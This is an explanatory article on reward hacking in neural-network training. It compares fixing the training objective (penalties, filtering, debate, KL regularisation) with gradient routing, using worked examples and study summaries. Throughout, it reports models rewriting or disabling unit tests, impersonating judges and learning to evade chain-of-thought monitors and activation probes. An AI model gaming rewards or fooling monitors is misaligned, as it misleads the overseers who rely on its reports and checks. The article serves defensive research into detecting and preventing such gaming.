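# Changing the training objective versus controlling where behaviour is stored in a network

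## Faulty rewards and the two places to intervene in a training step

Developers train a neural network by scoring its output and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring output more likely. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a stand-in for working code. A network can learn to raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

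Developers can respond to a faulty score in two broad ways. They can change the training objective by repairing the score, leaving out bad examples, or optimising the score less hard. Or they can keep the faulty score and control where in the network the bad behaviour is stored, so that they can delete that part after training. Both approaches usually need a person or a system to identify the bad behaviour, and much of the difference between them is in what happens when some of it is missed.

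### Gaming and proxy rewards

Training uses a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants (often called the true reward). Gaming means scoring well on the reward or the labels in a way the designer did not intend. The literature also uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", and some writers distinguish the two. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) ties reward hacking to exploits that a model learns during training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use. METR, a third-party evaluator of AI models, notes in a footnote to its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model receives no reward when taking its tests, so cheating there is evidence of what earlier training taught the model. "Gaming" here covers both exploits learned during training and cheating by models after training.

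In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes the gap between proxy and true reward easy to see. The model must combine a few given numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file containing the problem, with a blank for the answer, and another containing the test that checks the answer, and it may rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An attempt counts as gaming if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

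The researchers had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write about 16,000 solutions for training smaller models. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it sometimes altered the test or made it return "True". Following common practice, the researchers kept the solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which the filter could not catch because the altered tests let them pass. The researchers then trained smaller models on the collection, and afterwards by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the proxy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, almost always by disabling the test. It had not learned to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the contaminated data. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated even with that data, so a small share of cheating examples does not make every model cheat.

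Gaming does not require reinforcement learning either. Rogero describes work by Zech and colleagues in which networks learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The networks learned to recognise which hospital had taken a scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. They did much worse on scans from hospitals they had not been trained on.

### Monitors, recall and blind spots

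A monitor is a classifier, rule or judge that flags examples that appear to contain gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined several for programming problems: extra unit tests hidden from the model, language-model judges, a detector for edits to the test files, and human review.

Recall is the share of gaming examples that the monitor flags. It is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many gaming examples the monitor missed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions, which means that any program that passes has cheated. Language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on self-contained algorithm problems, but only 42–65% on tasks from larger software projects with many files.

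Without a method of that kind, we can only guess at recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches. METR ran two detection methods over the same set of runs. One looked for suspiciously high scores, and the other used a language model to read the transcripts. Together they found five real cases: the language model found four and the score check found three, with two in common. Nobody knows how many cases both missed. Both methods also flagged many honest runs, so METR used them only to choose which runs a person should examine.

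Recall also doesn't show whether a monitor's misses follow a pattern. Suppose two monitors each have a recall of 80%. One misses a random fifth of cheats, while the other always catches four kinds of cheat and never catches a fifth, equally common kind. This blind spot is much more dangerous than random misses, because training reinforces whatever scores well and a model can learn to exploit a consistent gap. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed gaming at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher measured accuracy, whose errors followed a pattern.

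*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy task to show how small such a gap can be. A model answers questions like "What color is a banana?" and earns 1.0 for the right answer. The faulty reward adds 0.1 for certain filler words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but never "indeed", even though adding either word to a correct answer exploits the reward in the same way and raises the score to 1.1.

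### What happens in one training step

Training repeats a short cycle many times. In reinforcement learning it runs as follows.

1. **Sample behaviour.** The model produces answers to some prompts. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.
2. **Score it.** The proxy reward assigns each answer a number. The algorithm then usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The difference is the advantage: positive for an answer that did better than usual, negative for one that did worse.
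3. **Compute a gradient.** For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would make the sampled answer more probable. The algorithm multiplies it by the advantage, so that good answers pull and bad ones repel.
4. **Update the parameters.** Each parameter moves a little way along the result. The learning rate sets how far.

In its simplest form the whole cycle fits on one line:

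change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log-probability of the sampled answer

Supervised training, where the model imitates examples, has the same structure. The examples come from a fixed dataset instead of the model's own output, and a loss replaces the reward. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the labelled answer.

The line above does not depend on why an answer scored well. If a working program and a rewritten test receive equal rewards, they have equal advantages, and the update makes both more likely.

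Objective remedies act early in the training cycle. Filtering leaves flagged examples out of training, so they never contribute a gradient. Better labels and reward penalties (amounts subtracted from the reward of flagged examples) change the reward at the scoring stage. Other remedies leave the reward as it is but limit how strongly training optimises for it. For example, regularisation penalises the policy for drifting from its base policy, the behaviour it had before optimisation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) divides existing defences along similar lines, into correcting the reward, regularising against a fixed proxy, and keeping humans in the loop. The last group mostly provides better labels, so it also belongs with the objective remedies.

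Gradient routing acts later, between computing the gradient and applying it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Once each answer has its advantage, the gradient for a batch is a sum with one term per example, so a developer can treat each term differently. The developer divides the network into kept and removable parameters. For a flagged example, a mask multiplies the gradient on the kept parameters by zero, so that example updates only the removable ones. The model still computes its outputs with the whole network, and the loss is unchanged. After training, the developer deletes the removable parameters, hoping that this also removes the gaming, and puts the rest of the network into use.

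Turner, who supervised that work, explained the motivation in a talk, *Gradient Routing* (Turner, 2024). Penalising a capability on a particular dataset can teach the network not to show it on that data without removing it. His alternative is to let the network learn the capability and control where that learning happens. Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to gaming. In the basic form of their method, the monitor's output determines which parameters an example may update but does not affect the reward, so training gives a model no extra reward for evading the monitor. However, the training code treats an unflagged cheat as honest work, so the cheat also updates the parameters that are kept. Whether routing is worthwhile depends largely on how much those parameters learn from unflagged cheats.

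### Three gaps in the labels

Either kind of remedy would work easily with a monitor that caught all cheating and never flagged honest work. Real labels are flawed in different ways, and the right remedy for one flaw may be useless for another.

Some gaming goes unflagged because the monitor misses it or because there is no monitor. Penalties, filters and gradient masks act only on what has been flagged, so they cannot target this gaming directly. Any protection must be indirect, either from a general limit on optimisation or because what the network does with flagged cheats carries over to unflagged ones.

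A monitor may catch some examples of a behaviour and miss others of the same sort, as would happen if people reviewed only a sample. Ward and colleagues imitated this with coding transcripts, half of which contained gaming, by labelling a random 20% of the gaming ones. Out of every 100 transcripts, 50 contain gaming and 10 of those are labelled. Discarding those 10 leaves 90 transcripts, 40 of which still contain gaming, so filtering reduces the share only from 50% to about 44%.

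**Rare gaming** leaves few examples for the monitor's designer or a set of removable parameters to learn from, even if every instance is labelled perfectly. Frequency also varies enormously with the task. METR detected gaming by OpenAI's o3 in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, one of its task suites, but in every run of one task from another suite, RE-Bench. A developer who looked only at the HCAST figure would have misjudged the model. Gaming that is rare in the data can also become more common in the model, as happened with the 1.2% in Countdown-Code.

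These gaps often occur together. A cheat can be both rare and invisible to the monitor, and the example below contains one.

### A policy with three actions

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a policy faces one situation and chooses one of three actions: an honest answer with reward 1, a cheat that the monitor flags with reward 1.5, and a cheat that the monitor never flags, also with reward 1.5. The designer wants only the honest answer. The policy initially chooses these actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the monitor's recall is 0.08 out of 0.10, or 80%. Recall depends on the policy as well as the monitor. If the policy came to cheat only in the unflagged way, recall would fall to zero even if the monitor stayed the same.

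The policy is a softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities. Each of the three actions has a score called a logit, which training adjusts. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over all three actions.

Without a remedy, the mean reward is 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 1.05. Each action's advantage is its reward minus that mean. The push on an action's logit, meaning the gradient of the mean reward with respect to that logit, is the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a general version for problems with many situations and steps, which reduces to this product when there is one of each.

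| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.045 |
| Flagged cheat | 0.08 | 1.5 | +0.45 | +0.036 |
| Unflagged cheat | 0.02 | 1.5 | +0.45 | +0.009 |

The honest action becomes less likely even though its reward is positive, because that reward is slightly below average. The policy samples this action so often that even a small gap produces the largest push of the three. The monitor has had no effect yet. The two cheats earn the same reward, and the flagged one gets four times the push only because it is sampled four times as often.

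These are averages over what the policy might sample. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the rule for a single sample. The chosen action's logit moves by its advantage times one minus its probability, and every other logit moves the opposite way by the same advantage times its own probability (all scaled by the learning rate). If the policy samples the flagged cheat, that cheat's logit rises by 0.92 × 0.45 = 0.414, the honest logit falls by 0.405 and the unflagged cheat's logit falls by 0.009. The three changes sum to zero, as they do for any sample, because softmax probabilities always sum to one. Weighting the flagged cheat's changes by how often each sample occurs gives the table's figure: 0.90 × 0.004 + 0.08 × 0.414 − 0.02 × 0.036 = 0.036.

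One averaged step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.893, 0.086 and 0.021 and raises the mean reward to about 1.054. The honest action's reward stays below the mean as long as the policy ever cheats, so further steps keep lowering its probability, and the policy approaches pure cheating with a mean reward near 1.5. The proxy reward rises throughout, so anyone monitoring only that would think the policy was steadily improving.

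Real training uses samples, which makes rarity matter more than it does in the averages. A batch of sixteen samples from the starting policy has about a 72% chance of containing no unflagged cheat, so most batches provide no direct training signal about it. When one does appear, its logit jumps by 0.441.

Penalties and filtering change what the flagged cheat contributes to this calculation, while routing leaves the rewards unchanged and redirects the update. The example is too simple for routing, though, because each action has its own logit and the two cheats affect each other only by competing for probability. In a neural network they would share parameters, so what the network learned about one could carry over to the other, with good or bad effects.

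## Better labels, penalties and filtering

Better labels, penalties and filtering are all attempts to correct the faulty signal itself. Penalties are the easiest of the three to analyse, because simple arithmetic is enough to work out how good the monitor has to be.

### When a penalty makes gaming unprofitable

Suppose a cheat earns g more than an honest attempt at the same problem. The monitor catches each cheat with probability q, and training subtracts a penalty p from the reward of every cheat it catches. On average, cheating now earns g − pq more than honest work, so it stops paying once

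p × q > g

A large enough penalty can therefore make up for random misses. If g is 0.5, as in the three-action example, the penalty must be above 0.625 when the monitor catches 80% of cheats, and above 2.5 when it catches only 20%. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough. The condition must also hold for each kind of cheat separately, so a kind the monitor never catches keeps its full gain, however high the average recall is.

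Penalties also fall on honest work that the monitor flags by mistake. If this happens with probability f, honest attempts lose pf on average, and the condition becomes

p × (q − f) > g

Wrongly flagging honest work as cheating does more harm when the penalty is larger. Random mistakes lower the reward for all honest work about equally, and subtracting the baseline removes most of that effect but leaves extra noise. Systematic mistakes do more damage because they teach the model to avoid legitimate behaviour that resembles cheating. For example, a coding model that loses reward whenever it edits a test file could learn not to fix broken tests.

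Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from the LeetCode website. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. The model receives a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3.0 for passing the tests, so it receives 3.5 for cheating successfully.

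With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3.0, cheating gets an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time and are wrongly penalised 10% of the time, so their average reward is higher, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, the averages are 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honest work. The penalty would have to exceed about 4.9 to reverse that, which is more than the maximum reward for a correct solution.

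g also depends on how hard the problems are. A model that rarely solves a problem honestly has more to gain by cheating. When Wong and colleagues trained on easier problems without any monitor, 60% of runs ended up gaming the reward, compared with 100% on the standard set.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found the same dependence in a similar coding task. Their two models tried to rewrite the tests from the start but mostly failed, because their own code could not pass the tests they wrote. They made honest attempts for a while, then returned to cheating after about 25 steps, this time replacing the checks with print statements. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to cheating sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. Easier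 problems are thus a remedy that needs no monitor, and the only one so far that also makes unflagged cheating less attractive.

### Penalties and filtering in the three-action example

The three-action policy from the previous section starts with probabilities of 0.90 for the honest answer, 0.08 for the flagged cheat and 0.02 for the unflagged one. The table shows the push on each action's logit with no remedy, with a penalty of 2 on the flagged cheat, and with filtering.

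| Action | No remedy | Penalty of 2 | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.045 | +0.099 | −0.0098 |
| Flagged cheat | +0.036 | −0.111 | 0 |
| Unflagged cheat | +0.009 | +0.012 | +0.0098 |

The penalty lowers the flagged cheat's reward to −0.5 and the mean reward from 1.05 to 0.89. Honest answers now score above the mean, so training makes them more likely. The lower mean also raises the unflagged cheat's advantage from 0.45 to 0.61, so training reinforces that cheat more strongly than it did without the penalty.

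For a while this does no visible harm. The honest logit rises faster than the unflagged cheat's, so the unflagged cheat's probability falls, to about 1% after roughly fifty steps at a learning rate of 1. A developer who stopped there would conclude that the penalty worked. But the flagged cheat is also becoming rarer, so its low rewards pull the mean down less. Once the flagged cheat is less than a third as common as the unflagged one, the mean reward passes 1 and honest answers again earn less than average. The unflagged cheat becomes more likely than the honest answer after a little over 200 steps.

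Training would have a different effect if the monitor missed cheats at random. If it caught 80% of each kind of cheat, each kind would earn 1.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.1 on average. Recall would still be 80% and the mean reward still 0.89, but training would push both cheats down, by 0.079 and 0.020.

Filtering drops the flagged samples and computes the baseline as the mean over the rest, which is 0.93 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.011. The flagged cheat's logit does not move, because the policy learns nothing from those samples. A policy that already uses the flagged cheat 8% of the time will keep doing so at about that rate until the unflagged cheat becomes common enough to displace it. Honest answers score slightly below the baseline, so they become less likely.

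If the code computed the baseline before dropping the flagged samples, honest answers would have an advantage of −0.05. Training would then make them less likely and both alternatives more likely. The flagged cheat would gain about 0.003 per step, even though training used no examples of it.

Filtering makes more sense when the bad examples come from outside the model, such as from a fixed dataset or pretraining text. The model may not have learned the behaviour yet, so leaving those examples out can be enough. In the Countdown-Code data from the previous section, for example, the proxy test let cheating solutions through. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, notes that filtering on the true reward removes the gaming that the model inherits from such data.

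### Random and systematic errors

Most early analyses of faulty rewards assumed that the errors were random, and on that assumption the news was good. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. A right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

instead of 1. (The quantity q − f in the penalty condition is the same index, applied to a monitor.) As long as J is positive, right answers still earn more than wrong ones and training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below that it favours wrong answers.

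Experiments broadly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions. Its accuracy on a standard test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But the theory does not explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances. With clean rewards it was 20.8%.

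Gupta and Joshi recount earlier work on reinforcement learning which showed that systematic errors can leave a policy doing almost as badly as possible, even if only a few corrupted states show high reward where there is none. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of this danger.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of checker errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where they could check every answer exactly, and then built particular errors into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, since the model learned to use another format. Gupta and Joshi report that when a rule rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

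Wrongly accepting answers did much more harm when the errors followed a pattern. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned full reward, so accuracy stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%.

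The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote with them. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to produce "python", the models learned to write what looked like a program, followed by invented output. The damage tracked how often the model used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much higher answers with the trigger scored than other answers. This is essentially the product of probability and advantage that sets the push in the three-action example. The models never learned to use a trigger that was rewarded only half the time, because its advantage was too low. Even an unreliable check can therefore be enough to stop a model from learning a loophole, if the check applies to every use of it.

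Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, and real ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this distinction and studies errors already present in a deployed test suite. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests for a set of short Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems. The wrong programs that passed these tests did not become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the model had no simple strategy for producing them.

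### Better judgements

How much better labels help depends on which errors they correct. Rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject correct answers because of formatting, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from methods of this kind at one to three percentage points with real checkers. These methods do not address gaming, because they do not recheck the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

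Repairing wrongful acceptances means finding them first. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approved a single colon as an answer, and a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In one experiment they review, researchers collected phrases that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. The average number of wrongful acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight of the collapses that these errors had caused. But a fresh search found new phrases that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

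Debate is meant to expose such weaknesses during training instead of beforehand. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on competition mathematics, with a weaker, fixed model as judge. In the baseline, the Gemini model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same Gemini model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remainder. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

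In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained them. Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The more useful result is probably that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak, because a developer without true labels cannot tell when to stop training.

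Debate shrinks the solver's blind spot but creates one that the critic can exploit. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but cut off explanations that might have helped. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them. They also mention a concurrent study with a similar design in which gaming got worse, though the model there had already mastered most of its problems.

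All of this concerns mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite flaw in a solution. It is unclear how well debate would work when correctness is a matter of judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way of labelling answers, without training the debaters. Kenton and colleagues report that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

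### Training against a monitor

The penalty condition treats q as fixed, but the model changes during training and may change in ways that make the monitor less effective. Baker and colleagues reported an early case in 2025 with monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They found that penalising what such a monitor flagged could fail to stop the gaming and lead the model to leave its intentions out of the reasoning, so that the monitor missed the gaming.

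Wong and colleagues studied how this happens when the monitor has no access to any reasoning. They ran each version of their coding task ten times, using as the monitor either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations. When they simply penalised what either one flagged, most runs still ended in gaming.

The model got past the two monitors in different ways. With the judge, it changed how it presented its cheats. The share of cheats with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% under the judge, and the share with neatly labelled printed test results rose from 5% to 21%. With the probe, the model first used cheats that the probe had always been bad at recognising. Later, its internal activations shifted so that the probe scored the same text as more innocent than it would have with the original model.

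Switching to a different judge after training might not reveal the problem. In the runs examined, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges the model had never encountered lost between 30% and 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that the judges may all have been too weak. More capable judges did hold up better during training, though all had scored about the same beforehand.

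As the penalty condition would predict, light penalties did not suppress gaming, and the model did not need to evade the monitor. Heavy penalties created a strong incentive to fool the monitor instead of solving the task. With the probe, a penalty proportional to the probe's score and weighted at twice the reward for correctness caused 40% of runs to degenerate into producing only wrong answers that the probe scored favourably.

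Filtering, which Wong and colleagues call screening, put less pressure on the monitor. When they dropped the answers that the probe flagged, the model's activations did not shift. This kept the probe from missing more cheats, but the model could still game the reward with those it had missed from the start. With the judge, filtering worked no better than penalties.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks, lowering the monitor's threshold to raise recall, using easier problems, and using either a stronger judge or a probe with filtering. In a medical chat task, the faulty reward gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Both improved monitors reduced that agreement by more than 20 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and gained reward by adding false details.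 The improved judge cut this gaming by 86 percentage points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of cheats in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

A good monitor can make a penalty work, but it has to detect the cheats that the model will eventually discover well, which is hard to check in advance. One probe, built from three earlier runs, completely stopped gaming when the researchers repeated those runs. It also stopped gaming in new runs, but in those the model's activations shifted away from the probe as much as they had from the weaker one. A developer watching only the gaming rate would have missed this shift.

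### Signals from inside the network

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIFT, a monitor that uses gradients so that it depends less on what an answer looks like. GRIFT adds small adapters to five layers of the network and calculates how those adapters would change if the model were trained on a given answer. It compresses the result into a short vector, then sorts the vectors for many answers into two clusters. A strong language model reads 16 typical answers from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the cheats.

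In one test, a disguised problem number gives away the answer to each maths question, and the model learns to use it while still writing out plausible working. An answer counts as honest if it stays correct when the researchers replace the hint with a wrong one. On coding and logic problems, GRIFT reached an F1 score of around 80%, a measure that combines the share of cases it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A language model reading the text scored about 10% on the coding problems and 40% on the logic ones.

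Wang and colleagues then used the method as a filter. They stopped reinforcement learning before gaming became dominant, sampled new answers, discarded those that GRIFT flagged, and trained the model to imitate the rest. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1% on maths problems and from 19.6% to 23.3% on coding. Training on randomly chosen answers instead gave 32.0% and 15.9%. A model trained without any hints reached 48.4% and 36.5%, so much of the damage remained. The effect on reliance on hints is harder to judge. With hints present, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 32.8% on coding but rose from 42.0% to 45.7% on maths, where accuracy alone cannot distinguish better honest work from continued use of the hints.

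GRIFT shrinks the blind spot, since it catches cheats whose written reasoning looks fine. But 12% of the maths answers it kept still failed the test with the wrong hint, and any kind of cheat that falls into the "honest" cluster goes into the training data. The experiment was also easy in one important respect, because the model was imitating a fixed set of answers and could not adapt to the detector the way Wong and colleagues' models did.

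Wu and Tang use their detector inside the reinforcement learning loop. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence takes a shortcut and the other does the job properly. The average difference between the network's activations for the two gives a direction that represents taking shortcuts. During training on the coding task, answers that score above average along this direction lose part of their reward before the algorithm calculates advantages, so that the baseline reflects the reduced rewards.

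The share of answers that rewrote the tests fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. The share of problems that Phi-4-mini solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, close to the 15.2% it reached when it could not touch the tests. An ordinary penalty based on a language-model judge reduced gaming nearly as much, to 31.6% and 23.6%. Wu and Tang attribute the judge's weaker result to its intervening only when the model generates answers, but they describe it as a training penalty too. The published method also reads the score at the last token of the prompt, which would give every answer to that prompt the same score. This is presumably a mistake in the description.

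Because the shortcut direction comes from sentences that have nothing to do with code, it might catch cheats that nobody has thought to label. Wu and Tang tested it on only one known exploit, so they haven't shown whether it does. They found that the direction barely changed during training, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty. The main open question is whether a model trained with the penalty would learn to avoid the direction, as one learned to avoid Wong and colleagues' probes.

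By contrast, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from known examples of gaming. It compares a model's answers before and after training to reconstruct the reward the model seems to have learned, then breaks that reward into separate features. It treats features that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of known cheats as suspect, and further training can ignore or penalise them. This can show why a known cheat scores well, and it may catch variants that rely on the same feature. But the method would treat a new kind of gaming as part of the legitimate reward if it shared no features with the known examples.

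## Regularisation and reward-model ensembles

Regularisation and reward-model ensembles don't need a monitor, so they can act on cheats that penalties and filters miss. Regularisation limits how far training can move the policy. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can lower the reward when their scores disagree.

Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score then serves as the proxy reward.

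### The KL penalty

The usual form of regularisation penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

KL = sum over all answers a of π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times more likely an answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then maximises

mean reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the training code subtracts β × log(π(a) / π₀(a)) from the reward of each sampled answer.

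The best policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so the reward minus β × log(π(a) / π₀(a)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × e^(reward(a) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this to the three-action policy from the earlier sections, in which the honest answer earns 1 and both cheats earn 1.5.

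| β | Honest | Flagged cheat | Unflagged cheat | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.768 | 0.186 | 0.046 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.460 | 0.115 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.754 | 0.189 | 1.96 |

With the KL penalty, the policy doesn't always cheat. The penalty applies equally to both cheats, so the unflagged one loses the advantage it had under the reward penalty. But cheating is more common than in the base policy at every value of β, because it still earns more reward. And if the third action were an unusually good honest answer that merited its reward of 1.5, the penalty would limit how often the policy chose it by the same amount.

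### How true reward rises and then falls

Human judgements are expensive, so developers can rarely track the true reward as a policy moves away from its base model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

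They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

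reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly optimising the proxy makes the policy worse. This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5 in the formula for reinforcement learning (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic). The gold score peaks at about 1.36, when d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 2.7, which is a KL of 7.4 nats. It returns to zero at a KL of about 55 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy models had a lower β but almost the same α. Lowering β to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to a KL of 20 nats and raises it by about a third.

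At any given KL, runs with a KL penalty had the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also point out that KL is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

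Later work has extended the curves, but they remain incomplete. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data. They reported only that more data helped, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

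It is unclear how far the curves apply to exploits like rewriting a test. They describe a gradual decline under a learned reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the reward.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward occasionally has enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy earns no more true reward than the base policy.

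The proof constructs the policy by starting from the base policy, choosing a high threshold t, and making all answers that score above t more likely until together they have probability c/t. These answers then contribute at least c to the mean reward. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly their new probability times the log of how many times more likely they have become.

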